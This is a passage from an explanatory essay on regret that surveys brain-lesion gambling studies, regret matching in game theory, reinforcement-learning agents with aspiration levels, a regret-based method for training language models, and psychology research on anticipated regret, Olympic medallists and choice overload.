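The best-known evidence that people learn from regret comes from a gambling game. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004) tested 18 healthy people and five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes. Participants chose between two wheels of fortune on a screen. Each wheel had two possible results, each a gain or loss of 50 or 200 francs, and the size of each sector showed its probability. Participants watched their wheel spin, then rated their feelings from −50 (extremely sad) to 50 (extremely happy). In some rounds they saw only their own wheel's result, and in others they also saw what the other wheel would have paid.

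Healthy participants who lost 50 felt bad if the other wheel had won 200, but roughly neutral if it had lost 200. Even winning 50 could make them unhappy if the other wheel had won 200. The patients were also happier when they won than when they lost, but the other wheel's result did not affect their ratings. Three other patients, with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, reacted much like the healthy participants.

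The healthy participants won 367 francs on average, while the orbitofrontal patients lost 110. The healthy participants made 297 francs in the rounds that showed both wheels and only 69 in the others. The patients did no better when they could see both wheels. Seeing the forgone result therefore seems to have helped only the people who felt regret.

The patients chose by expected value alone, which is the standard advice, but they lost money by doing so because the researchers had arranged for the wheel with the higher expected value to win less often than the other one. They did this to make sure that everyone had enough unpleasant results. Healthy participants gave expected value about the same weight, but they also tended to avoid the wheel with the larger possible regret.

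The way the researchers measured this tendency leaves room for another explanation. The most that someone can regret choosing wheel 1 is the better prize on wheel 2 minus the worse prize on wheel 1. The researchers subtracted this from the corresponding amount for wheel 2:

(better prize on 1 − worse prize on 2) − (better prize on 2 − worse prize on 1)

This equals the sum of the two prizes on wheel 1 minus the sum of the two on wheel 2, except when every prize on one wheel beats every prize on the other. The calculation doesn't include the probabilities, so someone who stopped trusting the displayed odds and treated both prizes on a wheel as equally likely would make the same choices as someone avoiding regret. Distrust would have been reasonable in a game where the wheel that looked better kept losing.

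In *Regret and its avoidance*, Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005) scanned the brains of 15 healthy volunteers during 192 rounds of a similar game, this time with displayed odds that matched the real ones. In half the rounds the computer picked the wheel, so the volunteers were not responsible for the result. When volunteers chose for themselves and could see both results, activity in the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex rose with the size of the regret. The share of choices that avoided regret grew over the session. As regret built up, the same region and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, also became more active just before a choice. Coricelli and colleagues conclude that people use the same circuit to feel regret and to foresee it.

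This fits the idea that regret teaches people something, but it is less clear that they learned anything useful. The wheels showed the true odds, so the result of one spin gave no information about the next. Coricelli and colleagues describe some choices as minimising regret "at a cost to expected value". The walker who leaves the umbrella at home after a dry day does the same. They used the same measure of regret as the earlier study, so some volunteers may have paid less attention to the odds as the session went on.

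### Patients who felt regret and still chose badly

*What might have been?* (Levens, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) challenges the view that regret is what makes people choose well. If it were, people who feel regret should choose better than people who don't, but the study found nearly the opposite. It compared patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle of the frontal lobes, with patients with damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, further out to the side. Each participant made 84 choices between two gambles and always saw the results of both. In some pairs, one gamble was clearly better because it had a higher expected payoff and less risk.

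| Group | People | Chose the better gamble | Effect of regret on reported feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 26 | 77% | Clear |
| Ventromedial damage | 7 | 48% | Similar to healthy group |
| Lateral orbitofrontal damage | 6 | 66% | Weaker than in healthy group |
| Damage elsewhere | 5 | 64% | Similar to healthy group |

The ventromedial patients felt as much regret as anyone, yet they chose the better gamble only about as often as chance would predict. The lateral patients felt less regret, and their choices were not significantly worse than those of healthy people. However, the study included only six lateral patients, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The evidence that the two patient groups differed in regret is also weak, because a direct comparison fell just short of statistical significance.

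These results may not contradict the earlier ones. Levens and colleagues point out that the patients in the 2004 study may have had damage in both regions. The lateral damage could have removed their regret and the ventromedial damage could have impaired their choices, without either problem causing the other.

Levens and colleagues warn against concluding that people can do without knowledge of forgone outcomes. Participants could choose well without learning anything because the odds were on the screen. The researchers had also quietly adjusted some of the odds to produce more combinations of results, which makes the game a poor test of learning. They expect people with lateral damage to do worse in a task that requires keeping track of what the other options are worth. Such a task would test the learning view much better than any of these three studies, all of which showed participants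 the odds.

Expecting feedback can also change people's behaviour before they have anything to learn from. *Regret Avoidance*, the abstract of a talk, reports seven experiments with 538 participants in which people took more risks when they knew they would see results, even if the risky option was worse on average. This increase appeared straight after the instructions, before they had seen any results. The speakers suggest that curiosity may explain it when people will see only the result of the option they chose, and a wish to avoid regret when they will see the results of both options. Foreseen regret could explain some of the difference between rounds with and without full feedback, but it doesn't explain why volunteers in the scanner avoided regret more as the session went on.

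### Regret as a running total

Computer scientists and game theorists have a use for regret that involves no feelings. They compare what a player has earned so far with what the player would have earned by taking the same action every time. After T rounds, the cumulative regret for not having played action a is

R(a) = (total payoff from playing a in all T rounds) − (total payoff actually received)

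The player's regret is the largest of these totals, which compares the player with the best fixed action.

This benchmark is easier to match than a perfect forecast. Suppose it rains on six days out of ten. Taking the umbrella every day earns 50, leaving it every day earns 40, and a perfect forecaster would earn 70. The walker who always takes the umbrella has a cumulative regret of 0, because no fixed action would have done better, even though the daily regrets on the four dry days add up to 20.

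In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) proposed regret matching, a way to learn from these totals. In its simplest version, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores any action whose regret is zero or negative.

For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the player opens with rock and the opponent plays paper, so the player gets −1. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. These differences are the regrets, so in the next round the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

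Suppose the player draws scissors and the opponent plays rock, so the player loses again. Rock would have scored 1 point more and paper 2 points more, which brings the totals to 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors. The next probabilities are therefore 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

It may seem rash to respond to one bad round by giving up rock altogether. But matching probabilities to regrets has a useful effect, whatever the opponent does. Go back to the second round, when the regrets were 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. If the opponent plays rock, paper wins and scissors loses, so the player's average payoff is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. On average, then, the regret for paper rises by 4/3, and the regret for scissors falls by 2/3. Multiplying each change by the regret already there gives

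1 × 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0

The same sum is zero if the opponent plays paper or scissors, so the opponent cannot keep increasing the regrets that are already large. The sum of the squared positive regrets can still grow, but in this game it grows by at most 5 per round on average. After T rounds, the expected regret is therefore at most √(5T). Per round, this bound is about 0.22 after 100 rounds and 0.022 after 10,000, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

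Hart and Mas-Colell's main result concerns a version in which each player tends to repeat their last move. Someone who has just played rock works out how much better paper or scissors would have done in all the rounds in which they played rock. They switch to each alternative with a probability proportional to this regret, and otherwise play rock again. If every player does this, the frequencies of their combined moves converge, with probability one, to the set of correlated equilibria.

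In a correlated equilibrium, no player could gain by replacing one of their moves with another each time it comes up. At a traffic light, for example, a driver with a green light does well to go because the others have a red one, and a driver with a red light does well to stop. Players who use regret matching can end up coordinating like this without a traffic light, because they all respond to the same history. Rock-paper-scissors has only one correlated equilibrium, in which each of the nine combinations of moves comes up one time in nine.

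A player can have low regret and still play badly, though. If the opponent repeats rock, paper, scissors in order, any fixed move averages 0. A player who also averages 0 therefore has no regret, even though someone who spotted the pattern would win every round.

The player doesn't have to see the forgone payoffs either. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, a later variant, Hart and Mas-Colell consider players who know only their own possible actions and the payoffs they have received. These players can use the times they tried another action to estimate what it would have earned, and their long-run play still ends up in correlated equilibrium.

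A computer can do all this without distress, using subtraction and a random draw. But a program computes its regrets every round because someone wrote it to, whereas a person has to be interested enough to work them out.

### Agents with an aspiration level

Regret matching compares a payoff with what the other actions would have yielded. An agent can also compare its payoff with an aspiration level, as the house seller did with the $300,000. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) asked in *The pursuit of happiness* why people compare what they have with what they expected and what they aspire to, even though doing so often makes them miserable. They tested whether such comparisons help in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

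They distinguish the reward that the designer wants the agent to collect, r, from the reward that the agent learns from. The second is

w1 r + w2 (r − Q) + w3 (r − ρ)

Here Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, ρ is its aspiration level, and the weights w1, w2 and w3 are between 0 and 1. A standard agent uses only the first term. The second term shrinks as the agent gets used to a reward, and the third is negative whenever the reward is below the aspiration level.

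The agents moved around small grid worlds with walls, one square of food worth 1 per step, and a few squares to avoid. Dubey and colleagues searched the possible weights and aspiration levels for the best agent of each type, then compared the agents on the designer's reward alone, averaged over 100 layouts.

| World (7 × 7 squares) | Standard | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
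|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1322 | 1447 | 2097 | 2067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1483 | 2669 | 2846 |

In the first world, agents lived for 2,500 steps, so the best comparing agent spent most of its life at the food, while the best standard agent spent only about half of its life there.

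A row of four squares shows why. The agent starts in the first square, the food is in the fourth, and the agent can move left, move right or stay. All its estimates start at 0. A standard agent gets 0 in an empty square, which leaves its estimate at 0, so it has no reason to prefer a square it hasn't tried. It wanders at random until it reaches the food. The food is three steps away, but reaching it takes 18 steps on average if the agent stays put whenever it walks into the end wall.

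Now the agent has an aspiration level of 0.95. An empty square is worth 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the first disappointing action has its estimated value lowered to −0.095. Actions the agent hasn't tried are still estimated at 0, so they look better. The agent soon reaches the second square, then the third, and then the food, where it gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which is enough to keep it there.

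### Why a lower reward can speed up learning

It seems odd that subtracting the same amount from every reward could help, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, as Daswani and Leike (2015) note in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Dubey and colleagues count each future step for 0.99 as much as the one before, so getting 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Subtracting 0.95 at every step therefore takes away 95, whatever the agent does. Staying at the food is then worth 5 instead of 100, and never finding it is worth −95 instead of 0, so the difference is still 100.

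The subtraction changes how the starting estimates of 0 compare with the true values. Fruitless wandering is worth exactly 0 to the standard agent, so it never falls short of the estimate. For the comparing agent, the starting estimate is 95 too high. Whatever it tries is disappointing, meaning worse than estimated, so it keeps trying something else.

A standard agent would behave the same way if its estimates started at 95. Its first empty square would lower the estimate by 0.1 × (95 − 0.99 × 95) = 0.095, just as before. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison does more than optimistic starting estimates can, which is possible when the aspiration level changes over time. But for an agent with only a fixed aspiration level, their learning rule leads to exactly the same choices as a high enough starting estimate. High starting estimates could therefore explain the exploration as well as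 low rewards do.

The same arithmetic explains why comparison helps when the food moves. Once settled at the food, a standard agent values staying there at 100, while the comparing agent values it at 5. When the food moves, both estimates start to fall by about 0.1 per step. After about 50 steps, the comparing agent's estimate drops below 0, so actions it has never tried look better and it moves on. The standard agent's estimate is still about 95, so it stays.

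All this depends on the agent being unable to end the task. Suppose reaching either the food or the poison ends the game. The food is ten steps away and gives a reward of 1, the poison is one step away and gives −1, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Without an aspiration level, the food is better, by 1 to −1. With an aspiration level of 0.95 subtracted at each step, walking to the food is worth 1 − 10 × 0.95 = −8.5, and stepping onto the poison is worth −1 − 0.95 = −1.95. The agent should now take the poison, because that ends the negative rewards sooner.

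### When high standards backfire

An aspiration level can cause an agent to make mistakes while it is still learning, even in a task that doesn't end. In a larger world of 13 × 13 squares, some comparing agents began to avoid the food. Dubey and colleagues traced the problem in a simpler version that sent the agent back to the start each time it ate. The more often the agent returned to the empty starting square, the lower its estimate of that square fell. Because eating led straight there, the food began to look bad too. One agent learned to take three steps to reach food that was one step away.

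They reproduced this in the row of four squares by setting the aspiration level at 0.6, three times the best value. The agent had learned the right actions by step 40, had some of them wrong by step 60, and had them all right again by step 100. Food was the right target throughout, but the agent's estimates took a while to settle. Adding the expectation term prevented the problem. If the agent expects the starting square to be terrible, getting 0 there is better than expected, which stops the estimate from falling too far. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped.

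An aspiration level that is too low causes the opposite problem. With a level of −0.1, every empty square gives the agent a subjective reward of 0.1, so it keeps revisiting empty squares and will probably never find the food.

Dubey and colleagues then tried a simpler task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of ten options with random payoffs. The best option paid 1 on average, and the others paid between −1 and 0.9. Over 5,000 turns, a standard agent collected 4,384, an agent with a fixed aspiration level collected 4,649, and one whose aspiration level rose over the first 200 turns collected 4,796. But the upper confidence bound method (UCB), a standard way to explore, collected the most, 4,876. UCB adds a bonus to each option's estimate, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. This encourages the agent to try neglected options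 without making it undervalue what it already has.

UCB assumes that the options stay the same, and the comparing agents overtook it after the researchers shuffled the payoffs halfway through. When the payoffs drifted at every turn, agents with a fixed aspiration level did worse than agents with none. The agent that collected the most in that task constantly raised its aspiration level, and its subjective reward kept falling. By the end, its aspiration level was 26.5, while its payoff had averaged about 7 per turn over its lifetime.

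Comparison did not increase the total reward when the ten options were nearly identical, with the best at 1 and the rest between 0.87 and 0.97. The standard agent collected 4,792, and the agent that compared rewards with a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 collected 4,786. Individual payoffs varied so much that an agent would have to try two options about 800 times each before a difference of 0.05 between them was as large as its standard error. The comparing agent's subjective reward averaged about −2.5 per turn. Dubey and colleagues advise people with many similar options to compare less, which seems sensible because finding the best one would gain them little.

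### Regret as a training signal for language models

In each of these tasks, Dubey and colleagues had to search for an aspiration level that worked. Regret doesn't require such a search because it is measured against the best available option, so adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change regret.

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Most methods assume that the preferred answer has a higher reward. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that it has lower regret, because people judge a half-finished line of reasoning by where they think it will lead and what the writer could have done instead. They define the regret of a step as the value of the best continuation, minus the value of taking that step and then continuing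 as the model that wrote it would.

Adding a constant to the rewards can change how much a model explores when data are limited, even though the best policy stays the same. The same effect made the comparing agents faster, but here it is a problem because nobody knows which constant to choose.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small model trained with the regret method got 80.5% right, compared with 77.3% for direct preference optimisation, a common method based on reward. For a larger model, the figures were 90.6% and 87.9%. KTO, a method based on the idea that people mind losses more than they value gains, did slightly worse than the regret method with the small model (79.7%) and slightly better with the larger one (90.8%). With the larger model, KTO also beat the regret method by 63.9 to 60.1 on Arena-Hard, a test of general answers. These results show that regret is a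 usable training signal, but not that it is the best one.

### Whether a low reward is unhappiness

Dubey and colleagues describe their comparing agents as less happy than standard ones, which assumes that an agent's subjective reward is its happiness. They make this assumption to draw parallels with people, and they acknowledge that they blur the difference between liking something and wanting it.

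The assumption matters because two agents can behave the same way while receiving very different rewards. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 in an empty square, while a standard agent whose estimates start at 95 gets 0. They make the same choices for the same reason, so it would be strange if only the first were unhappy.

Daswani and Leike propose a definition that treats the two agents alike. They define an agent's happiness as the difference between how well things went and how well it expected them to go:

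happiness = reward + 0.99 × (estimated value of the new situation) − (estimated value of the old one)

In the first empty square, this is −0.95 + 0 − 0 = −0.95 for the comparing agent, and 0 + 0.99 × 95 − 95 = −0.95 for the hopeful one. This number is the error the agents use to correct their estimates, so on this definition an agent's unhappiness is its learning signal. The unhappiness fades as the agent learns. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, since good and bad luck cancel out. By their measure, an agent that has fully learned where the food is and stays there is neither happy nor unhappy, whatever its aspiration level.

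Daswani and Leike leave open whether a learning agent experiences anything, and their definition of happiness fits human reports only moderately well. They tested it on data from a phone game in which 18,420 people gambled and occasionally rated their happiness. Happiness as they define it had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for the sum of the rewards. They call the result inconclusive because expected rewards in the game were close to zero, which made the two measures hard to tell apart.

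Their definition is closer to disappointment than to regret, so it leaves out some of what a person can learn from an option they didn't take. The walker who carries an umbrella on a dry day gets the 5 they expected, so there is no error to correct and, on this definition, no unhappiness, even though the regret is 5. A walker who is new to the area and learns only from such errors could carry the umbrella every day for years without finding out that they would be better off leaving it at home. To learn that, they would have to leave it behind now and then, or notice on dry days what they could have had.

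## Whether knowing about better options makes people less satisfied

A walker who notices on dry days what they could have had may learn something, but may also enjoy the walk less. How much less they enjoy it affects what they should choose.

The searcher who held 80 faced a similar problem. They put the distress of watching somebody else find 100 in the last box at 10, which made opening it themselves the better choice, by 79 to 78. But if the distress would really be worth only 4, stopping is worth 80 − 0.2 × 4 = 79.2, and a searcher who opens the box gives up the better option to avoid a feeling they have overestimated. The case for counting regret in decisions is strong if people feel it about as often and as strongly as they expect, and much weaker otherwise.

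### A lottery in which non-players learn what they missed

The Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postcode, such as 5037 ND, which covers only a small group of addresses. People who live there but did not play can learn that they would have won. In the State Lottery, someone without a ticket has no number to check.

*Consequences of regret aversion in real life* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2004) reports four studies comparing the two lotteries. In one, interviewers approached 100 people in Tilburg and Uden. Two others used a panel representing the Dutch adult population, one with 200 participants and the other with 200 players of each lottery. Zeelenberg and Pieters concluded that the Postcode Lottery can make people foresee regret about not playing, that this may influence whether they play, and that the effect depends on what non-players will find out.

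This is good evidence that people expect the knowledge to hurt, but it doesn't show how much it actually hurts. Non-players whose postcode has just won would know, but there are very few of them. After most draws, a non-player who checks the result learns that they would not have won.

### Expecting more regret than one feels

Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*, compared the regret people predict with the regret they report afterwards. In one of their four studies, students played a game based on the television show *The Price Is Right*, with a $40 T-shirt as the prize. Each student arranged some household products by price in two ways, then picked the arrangement that seemed more likely to be right. Some students predicted how they would feel if the arrangement they had rejected was right, or if both were wrong. Others actually received one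 of these results.

Students expected to feel more regret if the arrangement they had rejected was right, but those who learned it was right felt no more regret than those who learned both arrangements were wrong. In the other three studies, subway riders overestimated how much more regret and self-blame they would feel after narrowly missing a train than after clearly missing one. Gilbert and colleagues think people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise. Someone who pays to avoid regret may therefore be "buying emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

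Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, ran a similar game and found the opposite. Their participants played for $10 and marked their regret on a 225 mm line. Those who learned that the rejected arrangement was right averaged 146 mm, while those who only imagined this averaged 104 mm. Participants who learned that both arrangements were wrong felt much less regret, about as much as others had imagined feeling.

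Of the 30 people who learned that they had rejected the right arrangement, 12 said afterwards that they hadn't believed some part of the experiment, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. Those 12 had reported less regret than the other 18, at an average of 95 mm. Including them would lower the group's average from 146 mm to about 125 mm, which is still above 104 mm, but the difference would be half as large.

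Two differences in procedure may explain the conflict. Losers in the earlier game got a consolation prize, a sticker worth about $1, and the researchers waited three minutes before asking how they felt. Fernandez-Duque and Landers gave no consolation prize and asked at once. Regret may therefore be as strong as people expect, or stronger, at first, and then fade as they find a way to play down the loss. The searcher would need to know how bad the whole experience will be, but neither study followed anyone for more than a few minutes.

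Other forecasts have been both too high and too low. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, Sevdalis and Harvey (2007) found that people who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation had predicted more regret than they felt, while students who got better marks than expected had predicted slightly too little. Sevdalis and Harvey advise decision-makers to give foreseen regret less weight, which seems reasonable as long as they still give it some.

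Thinking about regret beforehand doesn't seem to spoil a choice either. In an experiment in *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (2025), participants who anticipated regret were more satisfied with their choices than those who did not. Without time pressure, their satisfaction averaged 4.64, compared with 3.83 for the others. With time pressure, the averages were 4.60 and 4.50.

Missing a train is a small matter, though. In *Without my Medal on my Mind*, Kudrna, Kavetsos and colleagues argue that near misses should hurt more when people have put in more effort and face more competition. They looked for evidence at the Olympics.

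### Second place and third place

*When less is more* by Medvec, Madey and Gilovich (1995) is the best-known study of Olympic near misses. Students watched television footage of the 1992 Summer Olympics and judged how happy the medallists looked. Bronze medallists tended to look happier than silver medallists, both just after their events and on the podium. Medvec and colleagues attributed this to the alternatives that come to mind most easily, with silver medallists thinking of the gold they almost won and bronze medallists thinking of finishing fourth with no medal.

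Later studies have not consistently found the same difference.

| Games | Material | Silver compared with bronze |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney 2000 | 90 television clips, rated by 26 students | Silver slightly happier (6.6 and 6.3 out of 10) |
| London 2012 | Podium footage of 113 British medallists and teams, rated by 756 people | Bronze slightly happier (5.92 and 6.06 out of 10) |
| Rio 2016 | 468 podium photographs, rated by 20 students | Little difference |
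| 2000 to 2016 | Podium photographs of 413 athletes, analysed by software | Bronze happier |

The Sydney figures come from McGraw, Mellers and Tetlock (2005), in *Expectations and emotions of Olympic athletes*, who offer a different explanation. Silver medallists may be unhappy because they expected more than bronze medallists did. In the theory McGraw and colleagues use, the pleasure of a result is roughly

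utility of result + (utility of result − utility of expected result) × surprise

where surprise is 1 minus the probability the person gave to the result. (The full version allows a shortfall to weigh more than an equal gain.) Suppose gold is worth 10, silver 8, bronze 6 and no medal 2, and each athlete gave their actual result a probability of 0.3. A silver medallist who expected gold gets 8 − 2 × 0.7 = 6.6. A bronze medallist who expected nothing gets 6 + 4 × 0.7 = 8.8.

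At the Sydney Olympics, bronze medallists whom *Sports Illustrated* had not picked to win a medal looked happier than silver medallists it had picked to win gold. But expectations had a modest effect. The athletes' actual finish explained 23% of the variation in how happy they looked, and the difference between their actual and predicted finish explained 5%.

McGraw and colleagues also tested the two explanations with 126 students who took a verbal test for money. Scores in the top tenth earned $7, the next tenth $3 and the next $2, and lower scores earned nothing. The researchers made up the results so some students had just missed $7 and others had just avoided $0. Students who got $2 after a practice result that pointed to $0 felt better than students who got $3 after one that pointed to $7. But among students with no practice result, those who got $3 were happier than those who got $2.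 If people simply compared their prize with the nearest alternative, the $2 group should have been happier.

If expectations explain the difference, silver medallists are disappointed, and we can learn little about regret from their faces. The London study gives some support to the idea that near misses matter too. Silver medallists looked less happy when they had finished closer to gold than to bronze (6.06 compared with 6.28). But bronze medallists who had only just beaten fourth place looked less happy than other bronze medallists, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they felt lucky to have a medal. These averages come from thousands of ratings but only 26 silver and 31 bronze medallists, so a few unusual athletes could have produced either difference.

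Hedgcock, Luangrath and Webster (2021), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Facial Expressions Among Olympic Medalists*, found evidence for both explanations. They used software to look for signs of smiling in photographs. The photographs came from 142 track and field events, according to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper. Allen, Knipler and Chan (2019), in *Happiness and counterfactual thinking at the 2016 Summer Olympic Games*, studied photographs from Rio and 192 quotations from silver and bronze medallists in the news. Silver medallists talked more than bronze medallists about how things could have gone better, but looked about as happy in the photographs.

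So athletes who come second probably think more about what they missed, but it is doubtful that this makes them much less happy. They also did not choose silver over gold. Their thoughts count as regret only when they concern something they could have done differently, such as starting a sprint earlier. Some of the silver medallists' remarks in Rio were instead about what their opponents did.

### Better pay and less satisfaction

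Some job-seekers look much harder than others for the best option. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, followed students from 11 colleges and universities through their final year. In November 2001, 548 students answered questions about their habits, such as whether they check other radio stations even when they are fairly happy with the one playing. The researchers called the higher-scoring half maximisers and the other half satisficers, after Simon's distinction between seeking the best and settling for good enough. They questioned the students again in February and May, as offers came in.

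| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Often fantasised about quite different jobs (1 to 9) | 5.17 | 4.02 |
| Wished they had pursued more options (1 to 9) | 5.09 | 4.52 |
| Negative feelings in November (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |

Maximisers earned 20% more but were less satisfied, by about a third of a standard deviation. This is a modest difference, and both groups were fairly content. The satisfaction comparison includes far fewer than 548 students, probably about 125, because many dropped out of the study or had not yet accepted a job.

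Fantasies about other jobs and wishes for more options seem to account for much of the difference. When Iyengar and colleagues allowed for them, the link between maximising and dissatisfaction fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that people are less satisfied when they keep comparing their choice with alternatives. But people may also fantasise about other jobs because they are unhappy with their own. Maximisers already felt worse in November, when most of the search still lay ahead. The link between these thoughts and lower satisfaction remained after the researchers allowed for those early feelings, which gives the idea some support, but only an experiment could show whether the thoughts cause the dissatisfaction or result from it.

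The students also rated their satisfaction before they started work. Maximisers may have been less pleased with the offer but just as happy once they were in the job, or even happier if the higher salary came with more interesting work. The jobs they fantasised about were mostly ones they knew little about, so the study gives better evidence about the effect of imagining better options than of knowing about them.

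### Longer menus

If comparing their choice with other options makes people unhappy, a longer menu should too. Adding an option can raise the value of the best one available but never lower it, which is why Liam the software developer had so much more regret than John the farmer. Researchers can randomly assign the length of a menu, but not a person's habits.

In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), people who chose from 30 exotic chocolates rated the one they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, while those who chose from six gave theirs 6.3. In another, shoppers could taste jams at a stall in a grocery store. Of those who saw six jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

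These results have not held up well. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) report in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* that an attempt to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket found no harm from the larger display, and that a new chocolate experiment found no difference either. They also combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged seven options and the large ones 34. The average effect of the larger menu was almost exactly zero, though it varied considerably between experiments.

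An average effect of zero could mean that menu length rarely matters, or that it helps some people and harms others. There is reason to expect both benefit and harm, because a larger menu is more likely to contain something that suits the chooser, but the runner-up is also likely to be better, and the chooser may expect more. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite experiments in which people who already knew what they liked were more satisfied with larger menus. A later meta-analysis of 99 results from 7,202 participants found that larger menus do more harm when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort.

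Having no choice seems to be worse than having many options. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025), people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than people who were offered only one. The people with one option had a numerical regret of zero, so numerical regret is a poor measure of satisfaction here.

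### The alternatives that come to mind

Numerical regret is calculated from the best option on the menu, but people don't compare a chocolate with 29 others one by one, so the regret they feel depends on the options they happen to think about. According to *Dispositional optimism weakly predicts upward, rather than downward, counterfactual thinking*, people who notice that they have fallen short of what they wanted mostly imagine how things could have gone better. Their regret depends on which better outcome they imagine and how often they imagine it.

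In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (2026) changed which options stood out without changing which were available. In two online studies, with 52 and 98 participants, people bet on one number out of 36, as in roulette. In some rounds, a banner above the grid of numbers listed between one and 16 "hot" numbers. After each loss, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they regretted choosing their number and how much they regretted not choosing the winning one.

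When a hot number won, people regretted the loss more than in rounds with no banner, by about 6 points in the smaller study and 4 in the larger one, though the smaller study had too few people to rule out no effect. Longer lists reduced this regret by 0.8 points per extra hot number in one study and 0.5 in the other, so a list of 16 produced about 12 and 7 points less regret, respectively, than a list of two. In a third study, 48 people looked for emeralds hidden under 36 blocks. They felt about 7 points more regret when they first had to pick out some blocks to consider but, as with the longer lists, regret fell as they considered more blocks.

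Petrova and colleagues conclude that regret is strongest when people focus on a few alternatives, because no single one stands out among many. That would help explain why having more options doesn't reliably make people unhappier. For example, a shopper who turned down 23 jams may not miss any particular one.

Attention may not be the whole explanation. In the smallest roulette study, whenever there was a list of hot numbers, it included the winning number. Someone who bet on one of two hot numbers had come much closer to winning than someone who bet on one of 16, and so had better grounds for regret. This is less of a problem in the emerald game, where which blocks participants chose to consider did not affect where the emeralds were. The effects were small in both games, and participants had only a few cents at stake.

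In a presentation reported by Medical Xpress (2008), Gilbert said that comparisons strongly influence how much people expect to enjoy something, but that people seldom think about the alternatives during the experience itself. For example, people have both options in mind when they choose between two holidays, but once they are on the beach they mostly think about the beach. This could be one reason they overestimate how much regret they will feel.

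### Seeing the better option or imagining it

People can also regret passing up an option without learning how good it was. Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Learning From 'What Might Have Been'*, studied this with a game in which players repeatedly pick fruit from one of three trees. The trees give ripe fruit 70%, 50% and 20% of the time, and players see only the fruit they pick.

In one of the researchers' models of how people learn, a player who gets a rotten fruit imagines that the other trees would have given a ripe one. The player starts with an imaginary record of one ripe and one rotten fruit for each tree, and so estimates that each gives ripe fruit 50% of the time. Each rotten fruit then adds a fraction of a ripe fruit to the record of every other tree. If that fraction is half, then after four rotten fruits from one tree, a tree the player has never tried has a record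 of three ripe and one rotten. The player now thinks the untried tree gives ripe fruit 75% of the time, even if the true figure is 20%.

In what Petrova and colleagues call the Grass-Is-Greener model, a player choosing among fruit trees always imagines that the trees they passed up would have given ripe fruit, which inflates their estimates of those trees. In another model, the player imagines a ripe or rotten fruit at random, with the odds set by their current estimate for that tree. This doesn't raise the estimate on average, so thinking about forgone options doesn't have to inflate them. When Petrova and colleagues tested people on the game, those who had to report their regret early on did worse than those who reported it later or not at all. Early in the game, players know too little about the trees to imagine accurately what they missed.

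This seems to conflict with the pricing game because the studies compared different groups. In the game, both groups learned how the rejected arrangement turned out, and people felt much worse if it was right than if it was wrong. In the experiments with blurred faces and job candidates, people who had seen the runner-up felt less regret than people who had not. Seeing a better option can hurt, but so can imagining that an unseen option is better.

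Suppose someone has a job worth 6 to them, and the job they turned down is equally likely to be worth 3, 5 or 7. If they always find out its value, their regret is 1 when it is worth 7 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.33. If they never find out, their regret depends on their guess. Someone who guesses 5, the true average, has no regret. Someone who believes the recruiter's promises and guesses 7 always has a regret of 1. Compared with finding out, not knowing gives the first person less regret on average and the second person more, while someone who guesses 6.33 has the same average regret either way.

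This assumes that they think about the other job equally often in either case. If they would think about it only one time in four when nobody brings it up, even a guess of 7 leads to an average regret of 0.25, less than the 0.33 from always finding out.

Seeing a forgone option should therefore hurt more than not seeing it if the chooser expected little of it, would otherwise have forgotten it, and learns that it was much better. Someone who didn't enter the Dutch postcode lottery but whose postcode wins is in this position. Not seeing the option should hurt more if it looked almost as good as the chosen one, the chosen one has disappointed, and something keeps reminding the chooser of the alternative. This describes the recruiter who nearly hired someone else, and perhaps the maximiser who fantasises about other jobs.

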